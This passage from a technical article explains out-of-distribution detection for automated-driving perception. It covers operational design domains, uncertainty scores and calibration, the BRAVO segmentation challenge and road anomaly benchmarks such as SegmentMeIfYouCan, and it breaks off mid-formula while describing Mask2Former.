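# Out-of-distribution detection in driving perception and its failure on near-distribution inputs

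## What an out-of-distribution detector does in a driving system

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Automated vehicles perceive the road through neural networks, and a network trained on clear daytime streets may misread a street in fog. An OOD detector, or monitor, scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The vehicle can then slow down, stop or hand control to a person. Detectors have a reputation for catching large departures from the training data, such as dense fog, but missing small ones, such as thin mist, even when the mist is enough to impair the network's perception.

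An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one, for example because it was recorded in another season, in another country or with a damaged camera. In practice, researchers set aside part of a dataset before training and treat it as ID.

### Why a perception network always gives an answer

A perception network turns sensor data, mostly camera images or the point clouds of a laser scanner (lidar), into a description of the scene that planning software can use. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a label such as road, car, person or sky. Object detection draws a box around each object. Each finding of an object detector usually has three parts, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe it: the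 box, a class label and a confidence score. (An object detector finds cars and people. It is a different thing from the detector that raises alarms about unfamiliar inputs.)

The list of labels is fixed before the vehicle ever drives. For each pixel a typical segmentation network computes one number per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and converts the numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

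$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The class probabilities always sum to 1, and the most probable class becomes the label, with no option for "none of these". Suppose a network has only three classes, road, car and person, and a camel appears in the image. If the scores for those classes at a pixel on the camel are 1, 4 and 0, the network labels the pixel "car" with a probability of 0.94. The calculation is the same whether or not the training data included anything like a camel.

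An object detector can also miss the camel entirely, because it discards boxes whose confidence falls below a set level. The planning software may then treat the lane as free. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, trace both the wrong label and the missing object to the assumption that every class the vehicle meets was already in the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a broader version, the "closed-world assumption" that training, testing and run-time data all come from one distribution. The network's confidence is a poor safeguard against these errors, because deep networks are often very confident when they are wrong.

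### The operational design domain and what it leaves out

Engineers write down the limits of an automated driving system rather than relying on its network to detect them. The system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. An ODD taxonomy is a standard list of named attributes used to describe an ODD. The best-known is ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023), written for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions.

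The draft that ISO (2022) circulated a year earlier divides such a list into three top-level groups: scenery (roads, junctions, traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light, data connection) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Each group branches into finer attributes, and a manufacturer must be as specific as the system's limits require. If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, the ODD must give that figure instead of just listing "rain". Attributes can also depend on one another. The draft's example is a system with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

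The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to set the ODD and the system to detect and respond when one of its conditions no longer holds. The conditions that the system must recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog and mist, lane markings, road category and, where it applies, geographical area. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking but did not change that list. UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted a regulation on automated driving systems. According to the law firm Sidley, the UN's global technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users.

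A clock, a map and a rain sensor can check many of the attributes named in an ODD, but conditions that nobody named are a problem. ISO conceded in its draft that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet where it operates, and asked for fallback manoeuvres for that reason. The published standard does not cover how to monitor the attributes. The EU's ODD conditions don't list dried mud on the lens (a separate rule requires the system to diagnose its own faults) or a mattress hanging off a car roof. An OOD detector appeals to engineers because it doesn't need conditions to be listed. It compares the input with the training data, and in principle anything unfamiliar can set it off.

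The ODD and the training distribution do not coincide. In Hodge and colleagues' example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it, even though the network may never have learned that sign from the few training images that show it. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD for a network that finds runways for landing aircraft, and only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in an existing training set, about 64%, fell within its limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. Authors also disagree about what an OOD detector should detect. Hodge and colleagues mostly use it to detect when the system leaves its ODD, while Dario and colleagues leave that to a separate monitor and reserve OOD detection for unfamiliar inputs within the ODD.

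### Covariate and semantic shift, near and far

Inputs can differ from the training data in two basic ways. Under covariate shift, the input looks different but the object classes stay the same, as when fog makes cars paler and softens their edges. The distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, while the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Under semantic shift, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also defines it, the input contains a class that is absent from the training labels. Li and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo appearing in the input to a network trained on city streets.

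Some inputs fall between semantic and covariate shift. A car with a large bullbar, for example, belongs to a known class but has a feature missing from the training set. Li and colleagues put such objects in a separate category, while Dario and colleagues count new attributes of known classes as semantic shift. Li and colleagues also use "OOD detection" mainly for semantic shift and classify covariate shift under anomaly detection, so two papers on "OOD detection" may be about different problems.

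"Near" and "far" describe how much an OOD input differs from the training data, in either appearance or object class. Thin mist is near in appearance and dense fog is far, while a truck of an unusual shape is near in class and a camel is far. The two scales are independent, so a camel at noon on a dry road is far in class but ordinary in appearance, and a family car in dense fog is far in appearance but ordinary in class. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Some call an input near when its class is new but resembles a known one, others when the image is only slightly degraded, and a result on one scale may not hold on the other. Both scales also depend on the training data, so a camel is not far in class for a network trained on images from a desert highway where camels are common.

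Distance in appearance is easier to control in a test than distance in object class. Dario and colleagues, for instance, added artificial fog to their runway images at three strengths, along with blur, noise and changes in brightness. Researchers can't adjust object class by degrees in this way, so they have to judge whether a horse-drawn cart is close to a truck.

### Score, threshold, alarm, response

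Detectors measure different things but follow the same steps. A function gives each input a score. If the score crosses a threshold that engineers have set, the detector raises an alarm and the vehicle responds.

Dario and colleagues built a deliberately simple detector that illustrates the first three steps. It measures four properties of an image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a probability distribution to each property over all the training images and marked off the extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. At run time, the detector classifies an image as OOD if any one property has an extreme value. Dense fog should push an image over a limit because it washes out colours and edges. The detector can miss a near-distribution input such as thin mist, which may shift all four properties slightly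 without pushing any of them over a limit.

More elaborate detectors use other scores. Some treat a low value for the network's highest class probability as suspicious. Others measure how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training images, or have a second network redraw the picture and measure how much the copy differs from the original. The score may belong to a whole image, one box or a single pixel. This matters in driving because a camel that fills 2% of the frame may hardly change a score for the whole image. Engineers usually set the threshold using ordinary data alone because they do not know what the unusual inputs will be.

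The consequences of an alarm depend on how the system responds. ISO's draft gives three options for a system that is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD): bring the vehicle to a safe stop, ask the user to take over, or continue with reduced performance. The European Commission's rules are stricter for fully automated vehicles. At the boundary of the ODD, the vehicle must carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally with a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². At that deceleration, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The requirement applies to the ODD, so an OOD alarm triggers the same manoeuvre only if the manufacturer links the two, in which case every false alarm stops the vehicle in traffic for no apparent reason.

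### AUROC and FPR95

Published tests mostly report two figures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

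In a hypothetical test with 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 foggy ones, the tester adjusts the threshold until the detector accepts 950 of the ordinary images. The other 50 trigger false alarms. If the FPR95 is 0.40, the detector misses 400 of the foggy images by accepting them and catches the other 600.

FPR stands for "false positive rate". "Positive" here means "normal", so a false positive is an unusual input, such as a foggy image, that the detector accepts as normal, rather than a false alarm. Some papers call the unusual inputs positive instead, and their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs that set off an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the unusual ones. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write a detector's requirement as a pair of such rates instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

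A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many foggy images. If the scores of the ordinary and the foggy images both followed bell curves of equal width, an FPR95 of 0.40 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91. With 1,000 images of each kind, the detector would correctly rank about 910,000 of the million possible pairs of one foggy and one ordinary image, but it would still let 400 foggy images pass at the chosen threshold.

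The even split between ordinary and foggy images also makes the detector look better than it would on the road, where fog is rarer. Suppose only 100 images in 10,000 are foggy. At the same threshold, the detector would raise 495 false alarms and 60 true ones, so about one alarm in nine would be real. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 changes when fog becomes rarer, so the number of false alarms per hour of driving is a more informative measure for a vehicle in service.

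Both figures also leave out whether the perception network's output is correct. They measure how well a detector separates foggy images from ordinary ones, but a network may interpret a foggy street correctly or fail on a clear one, as Dario and colleagues stress. A test of a detector in driving therefore has to establish whether the detector flags the change, whether the change harms perception, and whether the alarms coincide with perception errors. AUROC and FPR95 address only the first question. The second requires measuring the perception network's performance on the same images, and the third requires matching alarms with errors image by image. The 400 foggy images that the detector accepted might be the ones in which the network missed a pedestrian, and the 600 that it flagged might be ones that the network interpreted correctly. Some researchers respond by building monitors that target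 the network's errors directly, whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

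## Uncertainty estimates tested on shifted street scenes: the BRAVO challenge

The simplest OOD detectors take their score from the perception network itself. They assume that a network's output becomes less certain when the input is unlike the training data. The BRAVO challenge of 2024 tested how well this assumption holds for street scenes with fog, rain, darkness, lens flare and unknown objects.

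### One network's confidence

The most basic score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability the network assigns to the class it predicts for a pixel. For the camel in the earlier example, it was 0.94, so the camel would pass as an ordinary car.

Entropy uses all the class probabilities instead of only the largest:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when all classes are equally probable. The camel pixel has an entropy of 0.40 bits, well below the three-class maximum of 1.58, so entropy does not flag the camel either. Both scores come from a single pass through one network, so neither can reveal the mistake if that network confidently classifies camels as cars.

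### Disagreement between several networks

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and passes the same image through the network perhaps ten times, with different units switched off each time. The detector then averages the ten sets of class probabilities and computes the entropy of the average.

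A deep ensemble does the same with separate networks, perhaps five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ on unfamiliar input, where their answers depend more on the starting weights. Running five networks takes five times the computation for every image.

The entropy of the average mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input: a distant vehicle may cover so few pixels that nobody could tell a car from a truck. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data would reduce it. An OOD detector needs the epistemic part. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, describe the usual way to isolate it. For $M$ networks with class probabilities $p_1, \dots,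 p_M$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average of the networks' individual entropies. The epistemic term $I$, called mutual information, is whatever remains of the total.

Suppose two networks have to label a pixel as car or truck. One gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both networks had given 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. If both give 0.9 for a pixel on a camel, the epistemic part is zero. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs does not reveal it.

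### Calibration as conditions get worse

In 2017, Kendall and Gal argued in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to recognise inputs unlike their training data. The same year, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles and reported higher uncertainty on images of unfamiliar classes.

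Calibration is a stricter test than whether uncertainty goes up at all. When a calibrated network is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. To measure departures from this ideal, testers sort $N$ predictions into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_s - \text{confidence}_s\,\bigr|$$

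where $n_s$ is the number of predictions in group $s$. A network that is always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has an ECE of 20%.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how ECE changes as images deteriorate. They distorted everyday photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. Calibration worsened as the distortions got stronger, whichever method they used. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the median ECE across the distorted versions was 10.2% for a single network, 4.3% for Monte Carlo dropout and 3.2% for an ensemble of ten networks. In the worst quarter of the versions, ECE exceeded 16.4%, 10.9% and 5.3% respectively. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's advantage.

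Engineers often correct calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant before the softmax. They choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary held-out images. The correction worked under small distortions, but expected calibration error (ECE) still rose steeply under large ones. Very different object classes did not always produce high uncertainty either. When Ovadia and colleagues gave pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods returned confident answers.

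de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, ran a comparable test on streets. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of daytime images from 50 European cities in mostly good weather, and tested them on Indian streets and then on European ones in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Between Cityscapes and the bad-weather images, the segmentation error of recent networks roughly doubled and that of older ones tripled. Calibration error grew about fortyfold for all of them. The factor is so large partly because the error on Cityscapes was tiny, but confidence clearly fell much less than accuracy did.

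They also used the average confidence over each image as an OOD score, to separate Cityscapes images from the others. The more accurate networks did worse at this, and ResNet-18, a small, old network, did best. One plausible reason is that a better network stays confident on an Indian street because it segments the street well, which lowers AUROC without harming perception. But the calibration results suggest that much of the confidence was misplaced.

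### Ensembles on unfamiliar roads

Filos, Tigas and colleagues applied ensembles to planning instead of perception in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). They trained several networks to imitate an expert driver in one town of the CARLA driving simulator. Each network estimates how likely the expert is to follow a given path, and the variance of these estimates across networks is the uncertainty score. The test roads included hills, roundabouts and turns at odd angles, none of which appeared in training.

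For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before it. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network was not. Four seconds would be just enough for the 3.5-second stop from 50 km/h described earlier.

The ensemble also improved the driving when the planner chose the path with the best worst-case estimate. It completed 87% of the runs with odd turns (against 74% for the single network), 88% of those with hills (against 70%) and 42% of those with roundabouts (against 20%). Most roundabout runs still failed, so a warning would have been more useful there than a cautious choice of path. All these roads differed greatly from the training town. The single-network method had earlier succeeded in almost every run in a second CARLA town, and the experiment does not cover the range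 between that town and a roundabout.

### How BRAVO worked

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition whose organisers, from the French laboratory valeo.ai, received nearly 100 submissions. Entrants had to give every pixel one of the 19 Cityscapes classes and a confidence value. They could train only on Cityscapes in Track 1, but could combine seven street datasets in Track 2, including images of Indian roads and images from a computer game. Both tracks accepted networks pretrained on general image collections.

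The test images came in six subsets:

- real streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness, from a dataset called ACDC
- real roads with objects outside the 19 classes, from a benchmark called SegmentMeIfYouCan
- 500 images with synthetic raindrops on the lens
- 308 images with synthetic light flares
- 329 images with random backgrounds
- 656 images with inserted objects from 26 unknown classes

All four synthetic subsets consist of altered Cityscapes images. The organisers generated three of them for the challenge and took the fourth, which has random backgrounds, from an existing dataset.

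The BRAVO challenge measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. It measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). For error detection, it tested whether correctly labelled pixels had higher confidence than wrongly labelled ones, and for OOD detection, whether pixels on unknown objects had lower confidence than the rest. Fog and rain counted only towards accuracy, calibration and error detection, so flagging fog as unusual did not raise a network's score if the network labelled the foggy street correctly.

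The BRAVO index combines a "semantic" score, which combines accuracy, calibration and error detection, with an OOD score, which combines the measures for unknown objects. The index and both scores are harmonic means, so a low value pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average. An entry with scores of 66.3 and 22.5 gets an index of 33.6, whereas the ordinary average would be 44.4.

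| Entry | Street training data | BRAVO index | Semantic score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with linear decoder | Cityscapes | 77.9 | 69.8 | 88.1 |
| PixOOD with ResNet-101 | Cityscapes | 61.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| Ensemble of three networks | Cityscapes | 61.1 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| PhyFea | Cityscapes | 33.6 | 66.3 | 22.5 |
| InternImage-OOD | Several datasets | 62.6 | 69.3 | 57.1 |
| PixOOD | Several datasets | 60.8 | 52.3 | 72.7 |
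| Ensemble | Several datasets | 58.8 | 64.5 | 54.0 |
| SegFormer-B5 (organisers' baseline) | Cityscapes | 47.1 | 45.3 | 49.2 |

Extra street data brought no clear gain, which surprised the organisers. The top scores in the two tracks cannot be compared fairly because the winner of Track 1 did not enter Track 2, but two teams entered both. With the extra data, PixOOD scored 60.8, against 59.4 for its closest equivalent in Track 1, while the ensemble's index fell.

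Across all submissions, the semantic and OOD scores were uncorrelated (−0.05). Results on real fog correlated strongly with results on real rain (0.92) but not with results on real unknown objects (−0.03). Among these entries, performance under covariate shift therefore did not predict performance under semantic shift.

### What the winning entry changed

Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, changed the network but kept the simplest uncertainty score, which uses the maximum softmax probability as the confidence value. They started from DINOv2, a vision foundation model trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. They added a single linear layer to turn its features into class scores and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. They won by 16.7 points in the organisers' table and by 10.1 in their own report, which includes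 a stronger variant of PixOOD.

Kerssies and colleagues also varied the design. In the table below, the column on wrong pixels gives the share of wrongly labelled pixels that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the correct ones. The column on false alarms gives the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the pixels on unknown objects. Both figures are named FPR95 in the challenge. All values are percentages.

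| Network | mIoU | ECE | Wrong pixels accepted | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large, linear decoder (winner) | 76.7 | 2.0 | 38.8 | 12.9 |
| DINOv2, giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 5.0 | 63.6 | 4.5 |
| DINOv2, small, linear decoder | 66.5 | 2.5 | 44.3 | 20.2 |
| DeiT III, small, linear decoder | 44.9 | 1.7 | 54.2 | 38.6 |

Comparing the two small networks shows the effect of pretraining. DeiT III was pretrained on ImageNet, a far smaller collection than DINOv2's. Replacing it with DINOv2 raised accuracy by more than 20 points and nearly halved false alarms. Calibration hardly changed and was slightly better in the weaker network, which is possible because calibration measures how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, not how accurate it is.

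PixOOD's results support the same conclusion for unknown objects. Its OOD score was 83.5 with DINOv2 features and 64.0 without them. BRAVO treats only the 19 Cityscapes classes as known, so DINOv2's training images probably included many of the animals and objects that BRAVO counts as unknown. Features that distinguish a camel from a car make the camel easier to flag, but they may help less with objects that are also rare in DINOv2's training images.

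Mask2Former, a more elaborate decoder, gave the highest accuracy and the fewest false alarms on unknown objects. But it accepted 63.6% of the wrongly labelled pixels, and even the winner accepted nearly 40%. A manufacturer that chose Mask2Former for its OOD detection would get a poor detector of ordinary mistakes.

The ensemble of three networks accepted the fewest wrong pixels of any entry (34.7%), yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was 52.7%. Its confidence values ranked pixels well but were almost useless as probabilities. Ranking is enough for a detector with a threshold, but not for planning software that uses the probabilities to weigh collision risk.

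### Tests since BRAVO

Foundation models have not removed the problem. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (August 2026), Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich built a segmentation network on another foundation model, SAM2, and trained it on Cityscapes. They compared the plain network with several uncertainty methods on clear images and on Cityscapes images with the heaviest available synthetic fog and rain. Their "sub-ensemble" shares one encoder between ten decoders to save computation.

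| Method | Condition | mIoU (%) | ECE (%) | Wrong pixels in the more uncertain half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Clear | 76.6 | 0.95 | 76.2 |
| | Fog | 54.0 | 3.09 | 80.1 |
| | Rain | 46.7 | 5.09 | 80.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Clear | 76.1 | 1.30 | 80.2 |
| | Fog | 54.5 | 5.67 | 81.4 |
| | Rain | 49.4 | 5.33 | 78.3 |
| Sub-ensemble | Clear | 74.4 | 0.65 | 91.7 |
| | Fog | 51.1 | 4.82 | 89.5 |
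| | Rain | 45.7 | 7.07 | 83.2 |

In bad weather, errors were still concentrated where uncertainty was high. With the sub-ensemble, 89.5% of the wrong pixels in fog were in the more uncertain half of the image, compared with 50% expected by chance. But Landgraf and colleagues set the threshold separately for each image, so half of every image counts as uncertain, even on a clear day. The figure therefore shows where in an image errors are likely to be, but not whether a foggy image as a whole would be flagged. In both fog and rain, the sub-ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout were also worse calibrated than the plain network, contrary to what Ovadia and colleagues had found for full ensembles on photographs.

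Speed is another obstacle. The plain network took 59 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, while the sub-ensemble took 315 and Monte Carlo dropout took 656. At 50 km/h, a car covers 0.8 metres in 59 milliseconds and 9.1 metres in 656 milliseconds.

Smith and Ferrie, who had entered the ensembles in BRAVO, tested 39 configurations in *U-SEG* (May 2026). They trained networks on Cityscapes or on VIPER, a dataset of simulated streets, and tested each network on the other dataset. In absolute terms, error prediction and calibration collapsed under this shift. The sampling methods often improved the detection of unknown objects by more than 10% over a plain network, but no combination of network and method helped reliably.

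DINOv2 did not dominate as it had in BRAVO. Smith and Ferrie had trouble training it and call for further study. They also used the Mask2Former decoder throughout, and the BRAVO winners' DINOv2 network had scored only 64.5 with that decoder. The advantage in BRAVO may therefore depend on the simple linear layer as well as on the foundation model.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) similarly warns that overconfident object detectors can add risk in bad weather even where detection accuracy remains acceptable. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested the calibration of 3D object detectors under sensor corruptions at three strengths. Standard corrections fitted after training lost most of their benefit, while those that also accounted for data density did better.

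Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025), in *OCCUQ*, obtained more encouraging results for networks that predict which parts of the space around a vehicle are occupied. Their epistemic uncertainty score beat both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout at OOD detection. It also rose in fog and when cameras were missing, although these are conspicuous changes.

Pavlitska and colleagues tested a subtler shift with a model that combined a network trained on city streets and one trained on motorways. A third component, the gate, set the weight given to each. The gate's entropy was almost the same on roads that fitted neither category as on familiar ones. On the roads that fitted neither, the combined prediction was better calibrated than a plain ensemble's by most measures. However, total entropy was a more reliable score than mutual information, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

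### Mild and severe shift

Uncertainty rises with error, but by too little, and the shortfall grows as the shift becomes more severe. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, confidence stayed close to accuracy under small distortions and diverged from it under large ones. On this measure, uncertainty is most nearly proportional to error when the shift is mild, whereas out-of-distribution detectors are known for failing on inputs close to the training data. In tests on street scenes, however, de Jorge and colleagues found that calibration was already clearly worse on Indian streets in ordinary conditions.

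A rise in uncertainty that matches the drop in accuracy can still be too small to trigger an alarm. Suppose a network's accuracy and average confidence on clear images are both 95%, and confidence has a standard deviation of 3 points across images. Haze lowers both accuracy and average confidence to 92%, so the network remains perfectly calibrated. If the confidence scores follow a bell curve and the threshold accepts 95% of clear images, it also accepts about 74% of hazy ones. In dense fog, accuracy falls to 60% but average confidence falls only to 80%. The network is badly overconfident, yet the detector flags nearly every image because 80% is far below the usual range for clear images.

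*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tests the alarm directly, although its detector fits a statistical model to the data instead of using softmax confidence. It reports that detection improved steadily as the corruption became more severe. In one test, white boxes covered between 0.7% and 11.9% of the image. Larger boxes gave perfect detection, and the analysis left out smaller ones because the detector did not catch them reliably. The steady improvement therefore holds only for damage that the detector could already catch reliably. In a Cityscapes-sized image, 0.7% is a square about 120 pixels wide, which is enough to hide a distant pedestrian.

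## Unknown obstacles on the road: the anomaly segmentation benchmarks

In anomaly segmentation, a detector must mark the pixels of any object whose class was absent from the training labels, in a scene that may otherwise look ordinary. It scores each pixel separately, so a distant mattress can stand out even if it hardly affects a score for the whole image. BRAVO tested this ability alongside others, while three older benchmarks, Lost and Found, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, focus on it. The best detectors now score above 95% on SegmentMeIfYouCan.

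### What counts as an anomaly

For Lost and Found (2016), Pinggera and colleagues placed objects on German streets and filmed them with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. The 1,203 test images contain nine types of object, and the labels cover only the objects and the road surface. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that these labels count children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training data. They removed the affected images, which left 1,043 images with seven types of object.

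*Fishyscapes* (Blum, 2019) treats objects outside the Cityscapes classes as anomalies. Fishyscapes Static overlays such objects on Cityscapes images, so the street is familiar but the object often looks out of place in size or lighting. Fishyscapes Lost & Found uses real images from Lost and Found, with new labels that also cover the scene beyond the road.

Chan and colleagues wanted more variety than either benchmark offered. They also kept their test labels private, so that developers could not tune a detector to them. SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks:

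- The anomaly track has 100 images from the web with 26 types of object, including animals and unfamiliar vehicles. They can be anywhere in the picture and fill between 0.5% and 40% of it. An anomaly is anything that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. A car in a new colour does not qualify.
- The obstacle track has 327 images from Germany and Switzerland with 31 types of object, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Some scenes are dark or snowy. Anything surrounded by drivable road is an obstacle, whatever its class, and nothing outside the road counts.

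Chan and colleagues separated the tracks because "unknown" is hard to define in borderline cases. A van or a rickshaw may or may not belong to the class "car", and the Cityscapes training images contain unlabelled regions, which are therefore not new to the network. A vehicle needs a clear road whether or not an obstacle is unknown. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, give the example of a fallen tree, which belongs to the known class "vegetation" and is dangerous only because of where it lies. However, the obstacle track hardly tests such cases, because Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that also count as anomalies.

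### Average precision

Almost every pixel in a street scene is ordinary. In the obstacle track, obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels and the road around them covers 39%. AUROC is too lenient under such an imbalance, so the benchmarks rank detectors by average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall})$$

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of the unknown objects' pixels that the detector flags. A perfect detector has an AP of 100%. Random guessing gives an AP equal to the proportion of unknown pixels, which is about 0.3% in the obstacle track and 14% in the anomaly track. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that the detector Mask2Anomaly has an AUROC of 0.936 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found but an AP of only 46.0%.

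The benchmarks also report FPR95, which measures false alarms on ordinary pixels, as it did for unknown objects in BRAVO. In the obstacle track, even an FPR95 of 0.5% would mean about 1.7 wrongly flagged pixels for every correctly flagged one.

### Maximum logit and energy

The softmax function discards information that a detector could use. The camel pixel in the earlier example had scores of 1, 4 and 0 for road, car and person, which gave "car" a probability of 0.94. A pixel on a real car might have scores of 7, 10 and 6. Its probability for "car" is also 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

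Two simple detectors work with the raw scores $z_k$, known as logits. In both, a higher value means a more unusual pixel:

$$s_{\text{max logit}} = -\max_k z_k \qquad\qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The two detectors give the camel pixel scores of −4 and −4.07 and the car pixel scores of −10 and −10.07, so for either detector, a threshold between its two scores would separate the pixels. Neither detector helps if the network also gives the camel a raw score of 10.

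Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, tested the maximum logit on a network with DINOv2 features. It reached an AP of 60.2% on the filtered Lost and Found images, compared with 36.9% for softmax entropy. Both methods reached 42.7% on the obstacle track, so the maximum logit does not reliably improve on softmax entropy.

Methods that combine several predictions did even worse in Chan and colleagues' first results. On the obstacle track, Monte Carlo dropout had an AP of 3.7% and an ensemble had 1.1%, compared with 15.7% for the maximum softmax probability of a single network.

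### Training on pasted-in objects

Developers can also show the network some unknown objects in advance. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) set out the general method, in which the outliers used for training must not overlap with those in the test. For street scenes, developers usually cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes images. They then train the network to minimise

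$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels on ordinary pixels. The second penalises confidence on the pasted objects, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The detector Maximized Entropy pushes the class probabilities on pasted objects towards equality, while PEBAL and RbA lower the raw class scores there. The outlier set can be small. RbA, for example, uses 300 COCO images, according to *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025).

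Researchers have disputed outlier training from the start. In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić et al. (2019) answered a report of below-average results by arguing that the outliers must be very diverse. Shoeb and colleagues asked whether an object still counts as OOD once the network has trained on others like it. They also found that outlier training lowered segmentation accuracy (mIoU) on ordinary classes by 1.6 points with Maximized Entropy and by 2.5 with RbA.

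### Redrawing the scene

Reconstruction detectors find mistakes in the perception network's labels. A second network generates a new street image from the labels alone, and the detector compares it with the camera image. If the perception network has labelled a cardboard box as road, the new image shows bare road where the box stands, and the detector uses the difference as its anomaly score. Later versions regenerate only the road surface or combine the comparison with uncertainty estimates. Labelling, generating and comparing every frame takes too long for most real-time uses.

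### Pixels that no class covers

Mask2Former, the more elaborate decoder in the BRAVO winners' tests, divides an image into $N$ overlapping masks. Mask $i$ has a value $m_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 at each pixel $x$ and a probability $p_i(k)$ for each class $k$. The support for class $k$ at that pixel is

$$q_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)\, m_i(x)$$

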